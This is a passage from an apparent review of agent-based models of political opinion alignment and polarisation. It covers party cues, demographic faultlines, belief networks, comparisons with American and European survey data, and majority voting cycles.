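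On networks, a few very well-connected people (hubs) make consensus easier. They hear both camps, move towards the midpoint first and then pull their many contacts with them. In simulations on 25 real online networks, the threshold was lower where the number of contacts varied more. Part of this effect comes from the modelling choice to add up the influence of a person's contacts instead of averaging it, which puts far more pressure on someone with a thousand contacts than on someone with ten. When the hubs all began with the same opinion, however, consensus became much harder to reach.

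## Group membership, personality and party cues

Shared arguments can explain why opinions on related issues align, but opinions are also correlated across issues that no argument seems to connect. *A Structural Learning Model of Cultural Polarization* begins with the psychologist Steven Pinker's question of why people's beliefs about sex should predict their beliefs about the size of the military.

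The pairings also differ between countries. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, analysed surveys from 99 nations and found that right-wing cultural attitudes correlated negatively with right-wing economic attitudes more often than positively. Pairings change over time too: American attitudes to vaccines divided strongly along party lines only after the COVID-19 pandemic, as Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*. Enke (2020) found, however, that policy views go together in very similar ways across Western countries. Neither chance nor human nature alone can easily explain both this similarity and the differences elsewhere.

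### How small demographic differences grow

In *Why do liberals drink lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) looked for unlikely pairings of answers in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They used 22,572 correlations from 1972 to 2010. Liberals were more likely to enjoy jazz and reggae and to read horoscopes, while conservatives were more likely to enjoy country music and approve of spanking children.

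Much of the correlation between lifestyle and politics remained when DellaPosta and colleagues controlled for background traits such as age, schooling, gender and ethnicity, which are commonly thought to shape both. They suspected that surveys were missing information about people's friends, relatives and neighbours.

In one model, agents interact repeatedly with their neighbours and selectively adopt their opinions. The more two agents have in common, the more they interact, which gives them still more in common. Opinions with no intrinsic connection became widely aligned. When an agent's demographic background also influenced its opinions, even a tiny effect became much larger.

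A simpler example than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose that 55 per cent of young people and 45 per cent of older people support legal cannabis, and that the same percentages support a wealth tax. If the two age groups are equally large and age is the only link between the issues, their correlation is just 0.01. Now suppose that people live in neighbourhoods of 101 residents, each entirely young or entirely old, and that every neighbourhood adopts the view most of its residents held at the start on each issue. A young neighbourhood then has an 84 per cent chance of supporting legal cannabis, because the majority view in a large group reflects a slight lean more reliably than one person's view does. The correlation between the issues rises to 0.47. With 1,001 residents per neighbourhood, it exceeds 0.99.

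If age had no effect, each neighbourhood would still develop a package of opinions, but chance would determine which one. Across ten neighbourhoods, opinions would typically show a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction, while across thousands the different packages would mostly cancel out. The small effect of age leads distant neighbourhoods to the same package, which may be why DellaPosta and colleagues found that demographic influences could coordinate opinions even in very large populations.

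The example also suggests why controlling for people's backgrounds leaves correlations unexplained. A few older people living in a young neighbourhood would adopt their neighbours' opinions, and a survey that recorded only their own age would not include the information needed to explain this.

The surveys give stronger evidence that many lifestyle correlations exist than that they matter. DellaPosta and colleagues counted 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce only about 1,100 among 22,572 unrelated pairs, so most of these correlations are probably real. But in a survey with many thousands of respondents, even a tiny correlation can be significant. Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *What's Not to Like?*, examined which pages people liked on Facebook and found only limited polarisation in lifestyle preferences.

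Tastes and political views can be connected even when the connection is not obvious. The General Social Survey had no question about lattes, but later researchers asked about them and found that liberals drink more of them. According to Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, attitudes to globalisation explained the link, while income, gender and the local availability of lattes did not. Conservatives tended to avoid products that sounded foreign. DellaPosta and colleagues had doubted that a general liking for foreign things explained liberal tastes, because it could not account for liberals' interest in home-grown New Age spirituality. The latte result supports that explanation for one product, though social influence could still have aligned attitudes to globalisation with the rest of liberal opinion.

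### When social divisions overlap

Age, education and ethnicity can divide a population along different lines or along the same one. In management research, a demographic faultline is strong when these divisions coincide. For example, a team of two highly educated white women and two less educated black men has a strong faultline. The faultline would be weaker if one of the highly educated members were a man.

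Flache and Mäs (2008), in *How to get the timing right*, simulated teams of 20 agents with three fixed demographic traits, each either −1 or +1, and four changeable opinions between −1 and +1. The opinions start at random and have no connection with the traits. Agent i's feeling towards agent j is

wᵢⱼ = 1 − (sum of trait differences + sum of opinion differences) / 7

where 7 is the total number of traits and opinions. An agent likes another if w is positive and dislikes it if w is negative. Two random opinions differ by 2/3 on average, so at the start the typical feelings are as follows:

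| Traits on which two agents differ | Typical feeling, w |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.62 |
| 1 | +0.33 |
| 2 | +0.05 |
| 3 | −0.24 |

Agents then move towards the opinions of those they like and away from the opinions of those they dislike, and their feelings change as their opinions do. At the start, nearly all pairs who differ on every trait dislike each other, compared with about a third of those who differ on two traits and almost none of the rest. This makes about a quarter of all pairs hostile when the three traits are uncorrelated, and about half when the traits coincide. Every simulated team has equal numbers on each side of every trait, so diversity stays constant and only the overlap between traits varies.

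In 500 runs with uncorrelated traits, about 98 per cent of teams reached consensus, because most agents had more friends than enemies, and their friends pulled them back. When the traits coincided, nearly all teams split along demographic lines into two camps with opposite extreme opinions on all four issues. Each agent's friends now had the same enemies, so the members of each group shifted their opinions together.

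The order of meetings also mattered. Flache and Mäs separated some teams into four subteams of five similar agents and brought them together only after each had reached agreement. Only 15 per cent of these teams polarised, even when traits overlapped completely. Random starting opinions average out near the middle of the scale, so each subteam settled on a moderate opinion and disagreed little with the others when they met. Randomly mixed subteams made division more likely. Only 16 per cent of those teams reached consensus, even without a faultline, because a small group can easily contain a few hostile pairs, and the extremists they produce then divide the whole team.

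In the neighbourhood example, by contrast, separating young from old creates the disagreement. The effect of separation depends on how people influence others like them. If they average their opinions, separation can make them moderate, but if they all adopt the majority's side, it can turn slight differences into opposing sets of opinions.

A later extension of the faultline model, CoMSES's *Extended Flache and Mas (2008) 1.0.0*, found more polarisation when agents changed their opinions after every conversation instead of after hearing the whole team, and less when agents were more likely to talk to those nearby. All these versions treat traits and opinions as equally important to whether people like each other. They also rely on repulsion, which has little experimental support.

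### Learning which beliefs go together

People may also learn from others which opinions and habits belong together, without first adopting them. In Goldberg and Stein's 2018 theory of associative diffusion, people pass on these associations. Someone who notices that a colleague cycles and hikes may conclude that cyclists are hikers. This gives her a reason to take up hiking if she likes cycling, and to avoid hiking if she dislikes cycling. Two people can therefore share an idea of what goes together and develop opposite tastes because of it.

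Goldberg and Stein argued that this process can create cultural differences without any separation between groups, and that tightly knit clusters of contacts hinder it. DellaPosta and Davoodi (2021), in *The Complexity of Associative Diffusion*, rebuilt the model and found that the claim about clusters held consistently only in settings similar to small groups. In larger populations where people needed to see an association several times, clustered networks promoted differences as well as fully connected ones did, and sometimes better. Goldberg and Stein replied that DellaPosta and Davoodi had programmed the updating of preferences incorrectly. They reported that, with the error corrected, fully connected networks produced greater differences than clustered ones at any population size.

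Seckin and colleagues add groups to this kind of learning. Their model has 100 agents, split equally between groups A and B. Each agent has a belief network, a set of links between concepts such as itself, its contacts, the two groups and lattes. Each link has a value from −1 (strongly opposed) to +1 (strongly associated). Every agent's link to its own group is fixed at +1 and its link to the other group at −1. All other links start close to zero, so at first agents have no view on lattes and don't know who belongs to which group.

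Suppose Ben is in group A and Anna in group B. An encounter between them changes Ben's beliefs in two ways:

1. Ben learns one of Anna's beliefs, for instance that she likes lattes. On average he closes a fraction α of the gap between his belief and hers, so at α = 1 he adopts hers, apart from noise.
2. Ben adjusts a related belief to make his network more coherent. The expected change in the link between concepts x and y is (β/T) Σ b(x, z) · b(y, z). Here b is the strength of a link, the sum covers every third concept z, T is the number of triads in the network, and β is the strength of the drive for coherence.

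If Ben links Anna to lattes at +0.8 and to group B at +0.5, the product is +0.4, so he begins to associate lattes with group B. Because he opposes that group, his liking for lattes falls when he next adjusts it. Each adjustment is small because an agent with four contacts has eight concepts and 56 triads, and any given link belongs to only six of them. At β = 1, the greatest possible adjustment is therefore 6/56, or about 0.11, roughly the size of the random noise. Associations build up over many encounters, and the simulations lasted 2.5 million steps.

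By the end of the simulation, agents in both groups associated lattes with the same group. That group's members liked lattes and the other group's members disliked them, so the stereotype had become true. Chance determined which group adopted lattes. Most agents also strongly liked members of their own group and disliked members of the other.

Seckin and colleagues varied both parameters and found that the groups divided over lattes only when α was above 0.5 and β was above 0. With weaker influence, agents still developed extreme opinions about lattes, but these were unrelated to their group. A stronger drive for coherence did not always increase polarisation, because it could fix agents' beliefs before they had learned who belonged to which group. The main text gives the same thresholds for hostility between the groups, but according to the caption to those results, hostility begins at any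 α above 0.

An influence of more than 0.5 is high compared with the experiment by Takács and colleagues, in which participants closed only about a fifth of a large gap with a stranger. People may accept information about someone's taste in coffee more readily than an opinion, but the model uses the same α for both. Its groups begin with opposed loyalties, so the simulation explains how an existing rivalry spreads to new subjects and to individual people, but not how the rivalry arises. Seckin and colleagues present the result as evidence that polarisation doesn't require separate social circles. The population, which they describe as well mixed, is a random network in which agents have only four contacts on average, and group membership doesn't affect who those contacts are.

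### A need for security and a menu of ideologies

In Malka and Soto's (2015) menu-independent and -dependent influences (MIDI) model, personality shapes political attitudes because people differ in their need for security and certainty. A high need leads people to value order and protection, which draws them towards conservative social attitudes and left-wing economic ones. For example, they would tend to oppose legal cannabis and support a wealth tax. A low need leads people to value freedom and tend towards the opposite positions. This influence is "menu-independent" because it works whatever ideologies are on offer.

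In political debate, politicians and intellectuals treat only a few combinations of views as consistent. In many Western countries, the main ones are conservatism, which is right-wing on both social and economic issues, and liberalism, which is left-wing on both. People who follow politics notice when their views fit neither combination, and change their economic attitudes to match their social ones. For example, someone who opposes cannabis but supports a wealth tax stops supporting the tax. People who ignore politics feel no such pressure and keep their original views.

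Ávila, Rodriguez-Sickert and Guzmán (2025), in *An Agent-Based Model of Issue Alignment and Bipolarization*, turned the theory into a simulation. Each agent has a fixed need for security n, positive if high and negative if low, and two attitudes that can change. A positive value means a liberal attitude on social issues and a right-wing attitude on economic issues. The congruence of an attitude z, which measures how well it suits the agent, is −n · z. For an agent with n = 1, a socially conservative attitude of −0.5 has a congruence of +0.5, while a liberal one of +0.5 has a congruence of −0.5.

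In each period, agents meet in random pairs and their attitudes move closer together, but the more congruent attitude has the stronger pull. Political debate then pushes socially conservative agents to the economic right and socially liberal agents to the left. Finally, each agent's attitudes change at random, which represents the agent's own thinking.

Social conservatism went with left-wing economics when congruence with personality had a stronger effect than political debate, and with right-wing economics when debate had the stronger effect. Two opposed camps formed only when the effect of congruence exceeded a threshold. Debate affected this threshold and the distance between the camps but did not create the camps.

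Agents who only ever attract one another can still split into camps because the attraction is uneven. An agent with a high need for security moves a long way towards a conservative partner and hardly at all towards a liberal one, and these unequal moves add up over many meetings. Attraction cannot take anyone beyond the existing range of opinions, so any new extremes must come from the random changes. The biased attraction then draws suitable agents towards those extremes.

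Like topic overlap, congruence builds a link between issues into the rules, but debate can reverse the link, so the direction of the correlation is not fixed in advance. All agents in the simulation respond equally to political debate, which leaves out an important part of the theory. The simulation can compare a politically attentive society with an inattentive one, but it cannot show attentive and inattentive citizens in the same society pairing their attitudes differently.

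Ávila and colleagues report survey evidence that a high need for security predicts socially conservative attitudes in every country studied. This need usually has little connection with economic attitudes, or goes with left-wing ones. It predicts right-wing economic attitudes only among politically engaged citizens in countries where public debate strongly links social and economic conservatism.

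### Following the party

A party cue is information about which party or politician supports a policy. Some of the models above start with conversations between citizens, whereas cues let a few politicians change many people's opinions at once. If a party's supporters adopt its positions on both cannabis and the wealth tax, the two issues become aligned even if no voter sees a connection between them.

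Experiments show that people respond to party cues. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), American students judged welfare proposals that were either generous or strict. When they knew which party backed a proposal, liberal students favoured even a strict one if Democrats supported it, and conservative students favoured even a generous one if Republicans did. The students still attributed their judgements to the policy's content. Cues from opponents can also matter, as when voters turned against a policy that the other party's leaders supported.

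In a 2019 online experiment, Michael Macy and colleagues divided American partisans into separate groups and, in most of them, showed participants which party's ordinary supporters had so far been more favourable to a new issue. Participants tended to follow their own side. Because the earliest answers differed by chance, Democrats ended up supporting an issue in some groups and opposing it in others. Seckin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that associations between groups and opinions can be arbitrary.

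Party cues can align a population more when a small group of loyal, attentive partisans always follows them than when everyone follows them occasionally. Suppose two equally large parties oppose each other on every issue, and on each issue 30 per cent of their supporters follow the party while the rest decide at random. The correlation between any two issues is 0.30 if the same people always follow and 0.09 if different people follow each time. With 28 issues, global alignment, A, would be 0.33 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

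Polarisation can spread to subjects that have nothing to do with government, which *Effect of Network Homophily and Partisanship on Social Media* (2026) calls "oil spill" polarisation. Earlier simulations produced it among intense partisans, but it also appears in surveys and other data on the general public, so a theory that applies only to the most committed partisans is incomplete.

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the cue, so the cue must come before the change in opinion. Outside the laboratory, politicians may adopt a position because their supporters already hold it. Seckin and colleagues think the American split over vaccines could have begun either with prominent politicians or with people who disliked lockdowns and came to associate vaccine requirements with the same loss of freedom.

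### Who aligns first, and whether the pairing is arbitrary

The explanations lead to different expectations about which people should align first and how far the combinations of opinions could have been otherwise:

| Explanation | Who should align first | Is the pairing arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic amplification | People whose friends and neighbours resemble one another | Partly, since a small demographic lean can favour one package |
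| Faultlines | People in places where social divisions overlap | Yes, though demographic traits predict who joins which camp |
| Learned associations | People loyal to a group who know what its members like | Yes, until a stereotype takes hold |
| Personality and menu | People who follow politics | No, but the menu can reverse what personality favours |
| Party cues | Loyal partisans who know their party's positions | For voters, yes; parties may have reasons for their choices |

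The finding about engaged citizens supports explanations that involve parties and political debate. A model based only on conversation could account for this finding if engaged people talk more about politics, but not for why the effect of personality on economic attitudes changes direction in some countries. Party cues and the menu of political options both explain this change, but they are hard to tell apart because parties supply many of the options.

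Evidence on whether pairings are arbitrary is more divided. The experiment by Macy and colleagues shows that chance can decide which party takes which side of a new issue. But Enke found similar combinations across Western countries, which would be unlikely if chance decided most pairings. He attributes part of the similarity to moral universalism, the extent to which people are as altruistic and trusting towards strangers as towards those close to them. In his surveys, differences in universalism helped explain why the left and the right each support some kinds of government spending and oppose others.

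Western countries also influence one another's parties and debates, so their similarity could partly reflect the similar combinations of positions their parties offer. The results of Malka and colleagues fit this possibility, since the Western combination is uncommon worldwide. New issues offer a better test than established ones. If the publics of several countries divided over a new technology in the same way before any party had taken a position, a common psychological cause would be likely. If each public divided only after its own parties had, and the direction differed between countries, party cues would be the better explanation.

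## How the models compare with surveys

In American surveys, opinions on different issues are correlated, but much less strongly than in most of the simulations. There is also little evidence that opinions on single issues have become more extreme. In many other countries, a single left–right axis is weak or missing.

### How American opinions have aligned

In 1964, Philip Converse compared American voters with candidates for Congress and found that positions on different issues were much more weakly correlated among the voters. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) looked at whether ordinary Americans had since become more consistent. They used data from 1972 to 2004 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of election surveys.

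Baldassarri and Gelman distinguished issue partisanship, the correlation between opinion on an issue and party identification, from the correlation between opinions on two issues. Issue partisanship rose substantially, especially on moral questions, while correlations between issues stayed low and almost unchanged. They concluded that most people had kept their opinions and sorted themselves between parties whose differences had become easier to see.

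The two trends could diverge because issue partisanship can grow for a long time before alignment visibly increases. If party is the only link between two issues, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party. When both of those rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the correlation between the issues rises only from 0.04 to 0.09. When they rise from 0.5 to 0.6, it rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

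Alignment does seem to have followed. In *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski discusses his work with James Murphy. They found that Americans' positions on different issues increasingly align with each other as well as with their party. Starnini and colleagues also report a steady rise in alignment since the early 2000s.

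The increase was uneven even before 2004. Baldassarri and Gelman found that issue partisanship and alignment grew faster among wealthier and politically sophisticated voters, and that strong partisans also became more consistent. Political activists followed similar trends to everyone else. If passion for politics were the main cause, activists should have stood out, unless their opinions were already well aligned in 1972. The faster growth among sophisticated voters fits better with people learning from political debate which positions belong together.

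### Whether opinions have become more extreme

Scholars agree that American politicians have moved apart, but the public's answers on individual issues had become no more variable over two or three decades, according to research summarised in an early draft of Baldassarri and Gelman's *Partisans without constraint* (2007). Paul DiMaggio and colleagues had found growing agreement on race, gender and crime in the 1990s, and growing division only on abortion and attitudes to the poor. Later work also found growing division on sexual morality.

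Researchers who compare Democrats with Republicans find a much more divided country. Both descriptions can be true, because sorting alone increases the gap between the parties' supporters. Alignment also spreads people out on any scale that combines issues. If all issues have the same variance and are equally correlated, the variance of people's average positions equals the variance on a single issue multiplied by global alignment, A. With ten issues, a rise in the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 raises A from 0.19 to 0.28 and the standard deviation of the combined scale by about a fifth, even if the distribution of answers to each question stays the same. Researchers who report only a left–right scale could mistake this wider spread for people adopting more extreme positions.

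American survey data match models of hyperpolarisation only partly at best. Alignment between issues rose without opinions generally moving to the ends of the scale. This is compatible with weighted balance theory, in which issues align before opinions become extreme. It is also compatible with party cues and with averaging on a fixed network, neither of which requires opinions to become extreme.

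### Other countries

Social and economic positions are almost uncorrelated in the typical country that Ibrahim and colleagues studied. *Unfolding GAL-TAN* used Western European surveys from 1990 to 2017 and found that public opinion on traditional issues and newer cultural ones also has several dimensions. (GAL-TAN is political scientists' name for a cultural axis from green, alternative and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones.)

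*SimPol* analysed 20 political beliefs held by 37,118 respondents to the 2016 European Social Survey in 23 countries, including Russia and Israel. In Western Europe, people who placed themselves further right also tended to give more right-wing answers on other subjects. In Eastern Europe, self-placement was less consistently related to people's other views. Immigration was among the five most strongly connected beliefs in 18 of the 23 countries, and gay rights in 17.

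Several of the models do not easily produce a population that keeps two independent axes. In the mathematical version of the repulsion model, agents almost always end up on one line. The theorem gives no time limit, so societies with two axes could be ones that have not finished aligning. On that reading, a survey that finds two axes fits the model as well as a survey that finds one.

### Simulated alignment is too strong

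In their main run with 28 issues, Schweighofer and colleagues obtained an A of about 0.6. For comparison, Baumann and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of 67 questions in the 2016 ANES and found that, ignoring signs, the average was 0.2. The table converts between A and the average correlation, assuming that all pairs of issues are equally correlated.

| Population | Average correlation between issues | A with 28 issues |
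|---|---|---|
| Repulsion model, high involvement with little variation | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Repulsion model, main run | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| American survey, 2016 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| The same, if each question has a reliability of 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The correlations in the survey are uneven, so its values of A are approximate. Still, the correlation in the main run is two to three times that in the survey, even after a generous correction for careless answers.

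The correlation of 0.54 that Ibrahim and colleagues found between Americans' social and economic positions need not contradict this, because it compares scales built from several questions. Averaging the answers cancels out some of what is peculiar to each question, which strengthens correlations. If all questions correlate at 0.19, two scales of five questions each correlate at about 0.54. If the questions correlated at 0.59, as in the main run, the same scales would correlate at 0.88.

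Adjusting the settings may not be enough to fix this, because real electorates seem to be in the narrow gap between the model's unaligned and strongly aligned states.

This could be because surveys mix people whose opinions on different issues are correlated with people whose opinions are not. If a third of the population has correlations of 0.6 and the rest have none, the correlation in the whole population is 0.2, provided that both groups have the same averages and spread. The model might then describe attentive citizens reasonably well and everyone else badly. Within a single run, agents who differ in involvement also differ in alignment, so researchers could compare this difference with the difference between attentive and inattentive respondents.

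### Sixty-seven questions from 2016

Baumann and colleagues also used the survey to look for the three final states of their own model, in which issues share arguments. They started with 1,842 questions put to 4,270 respondents and kept those that had at least four answer options and recorded both which side a person took and how strongly, leaving out questions about parties and presidential candidates. They chose three pairs of questions as illustrations.

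| Questions | Variances | Correlation | Corresponding state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade agreements; use of military force | 0.08, 0.25 | 0.02 | Consensus |
| Voting as a duty or a choice; the 2010 health care law | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.03 | Four camps |
| Bathroom rules for transgender people; a border wall with Mexico | 0.62, 0.49 | 0.44 | Two aligned camps |

These values imply a scale from −1 to +1, on which answers spread evenly over seven options have a variance of 0.44. Opinions on bathrooms and on the wall are therefore somewhat more divided than an even spread. Their correlation of 0.44 is strikingly high for two subjects with so little in common, but in the simulation with two camps it is nearly 1. If everyone took one of two sides on each issue, and each side had half the population, a correlation of 0.44 would mean that 28 per cent of people held a mixed position, whereas in the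 simulation such people disappear.

Measurement error cannot fully account for the difference. If each question had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.44 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.63.

Three pairs out of 2,211 can show that such combinations exist, but not how common they are. The full set of correlations is a better test of the model, which implies that controversial issues align more easily. Baumann and colleagues found only a slight tendency for more divisive questions to have stronger correlations, and both strong and weak correlations occurred at every level of division.

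Careless answering is a simpler explanation for even the slight tendency. Suppose it adds a variance of 0.1 to every question. A question on which true opinions have a variance of 0.5 then has a reliability of 0.83, while one with a variance of 0.2 has a reliability of only 0.67. The second question's correlations with other questions will look weaker even if the underlying opinions are just as strongly correlated.

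Party loyalty could also explain the correlation between opinions on bathrooms and the wall. If opinion on each correlates with party at 0.66, the two will correlate at 0.44 without any shared arguments. Leaving out questions about parties does not remove the influence of parties on the other answers. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may be responsible and that the survey has no data on social contacts or on how opinions changed.

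### Matching the shape of the answers

*Ideological polarization in static networks* compares whole distributions, not just correlations. It uses 11 questions from the 2020 ANES, on subjects such as school vaccination, gun purchases and the border wall, and combines them into 55 pairs. For each pair, a two-dimensional histogram shows how many respondents gave each combination of answers.

The comparison relies on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average,

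distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The researchers simulated 100 populations for every combination of homophily (β) and topic overlap. They then matched each survey histogram to the combination with the smallest average distance.

They also sorted the survey histograms into two groups without using the model. The first group contained pairs of issues on which people broadly agreed or were divided over only one issue, and the second contained pairs with division over both. Pairs in the first group were closest to simulations with low homophily and no overlap. Pairs in the second were closest to simulations with either high homophily and little overlap or low homophily and a large overlap.

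This shows that the model can be used to distinguish the kinds of distribution that occur in the survey. It is weaker evidence that the model's explanation is right, partly because the researchers chose the questions to include both agreement and division. Each question also appears in ten of the 55 pairs, so the pairs are not independent tests. The method finds a closest setting for any histogram, however poor the match.

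A more basic difficulty is that some of the 55 pairs match simulations with high homophily and others match simulations with low homophily, even though all the pairs come from the same survey of the same society. People may choose their company by their views on immigration and not by their views on opioids, but the model would then need homophily to depend on the issue. If homophily instead describes how people form ties in general, one value should fit all the pairs.

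The researchers also removed neutral answers, because the model has no agents who decline to take a side. They argue that including neutral answers would change all the distances in a similar way. But the share of neutral answers can differ between questions, and removing them makes opinion look more divided. If the average answer is neutral and 30 per cent of respondents gave the neutral answer, removing them raises the variance from 0.30 to 0.43, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.4 for calling a simulated population polarised.

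The classification method matters for intermediate cases such as bathrooms and the wall. The covariance of that pair is about 0.24, calculated from the variances and correlation that Baumann and colleagues report. *Ideological polarization in static networks* classifies a simulation as ideologically polarised only if the covariance exceeds 0.25, so Baumann and colleagues' best example of two aligned camps would narrowly count as uncorrelated. The Jensen–Shannon distance gives a similar result. If everyone took a side, a distribution with a correlation of 0.44 would be at a distance of 0.19 from four equal camps and 0.40 from two. Two camps become the closer match only when the correlation exceeds about 0.66.

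### Predicting attitudes over 44 years

Schweighofer and Garcia tested weighted balance theory on 44 years of ANES data. They report that it predicted respondents' attitudes better than competing models did and that a calibrated version of their simulation reproduced properties of the observed opinion distributions.

The long period is an advantage over a test on one election, such as the 2016 test of the original theory, because a pattern that depends on two unusual candidates would not last for decades. But the ANES mostly interviews new people each time, so success in many surveys shows that the relation between opinions and attitudes is stable without showing that individuals change their opinions to fit their feelings. In the simulation, that change produces alignment.

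Calibration also gives the modeller some freedom, because varying the equanimity parameter between agents in different ways can produce a wide range of populations. A harder test would be to calibrate the model on the surveys up to 2004, when issues were still weakly aligned, and check whether it predicts the later rise without further adjustment.

### Belief networks in 23 countries

Baumann and colleagues compared the results of a simulation with a survey, whereas *SimPol* uses survey data to set some of the simulation's rules. For each of the 23 countries, it estimates a network of links between the 20 beliefs. A positive link means that people who are more right-wing on one subject tend to be more right-wing on the other, after allowing for the remaining beliefs.

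Every simulated citizen of a country then has that country's network. At each step, the program picks an agent and one of its beliefs, and the agent is more likely to adopt a new value if this lowers its dissonance:

D = −β_pers Σ bᵢbⱼwᵢⱼ − β_soc Σ bᵢcᵢ

The first sum covers pairs of the agent's own beliefs, where b is the value of a belief and w is the strength of the link between two of them. The second covers the agent's contacts, where c is a contact's value for the same belief. β_pers sets how much agents care about being consistent, and β_soc sets how much they care about agreeing with their contacts.

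Each simulation had 2,000 agents with random starting beliefs. When agents cared little about consistency, polarisation was low, as in the simulated Britain and Russia. When they cared a lot about consistency and little about their contacts, Western European countries became highly polarised and Eastern European ones moderately so. Making agents care more about their contacts reduced polarisation in the West and brought the two regions closer together.

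The division between East and West in these results comes from the networks, because the agents are otherwise identical. The results show what follows if the networks work as the model assumes. To test that assumption, the researchers would have to compare simulated polarisation with polarisation measured in the same countries. They did not calibrate the model to the survey in this way.

This approach also risks being circular. The survey shows which beliefs go together across people, and the model assumes these links come from each person's need for consistency. But if people hold both beliefs because their friends or their party do, the links result from social influence, and the model assumes the pattern it is meant to explain.

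The two camps in the most polarised simulations hardly depend on conversation between agents. Reversing all of an agent's beliefs leaves the first sum unchanged, so a consistent set of beliefs and its exact opposite are equally stable, and agents who start with random beliefs settle into one or the other without talking to anyone. Repulsion between opponents could produce the same final result.

*SimPol* also reports that simulated polarisation was higher in countries whose links had a larger sum, counting negative links as negative. This sum depends on how the researchers coded the questions. Reversing the scale of one belief flips the sign of all its links, which changes the sum but not the simulation's outcome, apart from the label. A country where conservative social views are strongly linked to left-wing economic views could have a small sum and still polarise strongly.

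### Why a matching distribution does not identify its cause

The same distribution of answers can result from entirely different processes. Consider two issues on which 36 per cent of people support both policies, 36 per cent oppose both and 14 per cent hold each of the mixed positions. The correlation is 0.44, as for bathrooms and the wall. Two of the mechanisms from the section on groups and parties can produce these figures exactly, or very nearly:

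- **Party cues.** Two equally large parties take opposite sides on both issues. On each issue, 44 per cent of their supporters, always the same people, follow the party, and the rest decide at random.
- **Local majorities.** Young people support each policy at a rate of 55 per cent and older people at 45 per cent. They live in separate neighbourhoods of 91 residents, and everyone adopts the local majority's original view on each issue.

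A survey covering only the two policies could not distinguish these societies, however large its sample. But if both parties reversed their position on one policy, the correlation would become negative in the first society and stay the same in the second. If people moved house at random before taking up the local view, the correlation would nearly vanish in the second society and stay the same in the first.

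Asking respondents their age, party and place of residence would distinguish the two societies above, because opinions are uniform within neighbourhoods in only one of them. This would help less in real populations, where neighbours share parties, churches and newspapers, so several explanations predict the same correlations between opinions and background traits. Repulsion, shared arguments and the need for consistency can also each produce two aligned camps, and more than one of them may operate in the same population.

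A single survey also doesn't show whether a population has reached its final state. A correlation of 0.44 could be stable, rising towards 1, or falling as an earlier alignment fades. Repeated surveys that sample new people each time show the direction of change, but not which individuals changed their opinions or whom they had been talking to. They can therefore rule out a model that predicts the wrong direction.

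### Data that could separate the mechanisms

Different data would test different explanations. Panel studies could test several of them, especially if they also interviewed people's friends, relatives or colleagues.

| Explanation | Data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | A panel that includes people's contacts and covers many issues | People drop a view after learning that someone they usually disagree with shares it |
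| Shared arguments | An experiment that gives randomly chosen participants a new argument about one issue | Opinions also change on other issues the argument bears on, but not on unrelated ones |
| Local influence | A panel of people assigned at random to housing or workplaces | Newcomers gradually adopt the combination of views around them |
| Party cues | A panel that covers the period before and after a party changes its position | Supporters change their opinion after the party does, and opponents do not follow |
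| Need for consistency | A panel of people who rarely discuss politics | Their opinions become more aligned without outside influence |

Random assignment matters because friends can hold similar views for several reasons. They may have influenced each other, become friends because they already agreed, or reacted to the same news. A panel survey can show whether the similarity came before the friendship, but not whether the same news changed both friends' minds.

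Baumann and colleagues knew of no data set that covers many issues and also records social contacts and change over time. They suggest building one from social media, where researchers can observe who interacts with whom. But users choose what to post, so people with mild or mixed opinions may say nothing and be missing from the data.

Even a good panel would need several questions on each issue, because random errors in the answers can look like social influence. Suppose that answers have a reliability of 0.7 and the population's average is neutral. Among people who answer +0.8 in one interview, the average answer in the next would be about +0.56, even if no one had changed their mind. If their friends were moderates, this would look like attraction towards the friends. The apparent shift towards the middle could also hide a real move away from an opponent, which would make repulsion hard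 to detect.

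## Majority decisions and party competition in an aligned population

Voting turns opinions into decisions, a separate step from the changes of opinion in the earlier models. Someone who loses a vote need not change her mind, and the same opinion vectors can lead to different decisions under different voting rules. Alignment determines whether the people who lose on one issue also lose on the next.

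### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla vote on proposals about cannabis and the wealth tax. Anna's position on the two issues is (+0.8, +0.2), Ben's is (+0.2, −0.4) and Carla's is now (−0.4, +0.8). Each voter supports the nearer of any two proposals. The table gives their distances from three proposals.

| | P (+0.6, 0) | Q (0, 0) | R (+0.2, +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
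| Anna | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Carla | 1.28 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Ben and Carla prefer Q to P, Anna and Carla prefer R to Q, and Anna and Ben prefer P to R. Each proposal loses to one of the others, which makes this a majority cycle. If the three voters compare two proposals and then compare the winner with the third, the proposal that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

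Cycles are hard to rule out when there is more than one issue. On two issues, a proposal is safe from defeat only if every straight line through it has at least half the voters on each side, counting those on the line. The neutral point passes this test in the four-corner population. But Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such a balance requires voters to be arranged symmetrically, which would be a coincidence in a real electorate. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that without this balance, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any combination of policies to almost any other.

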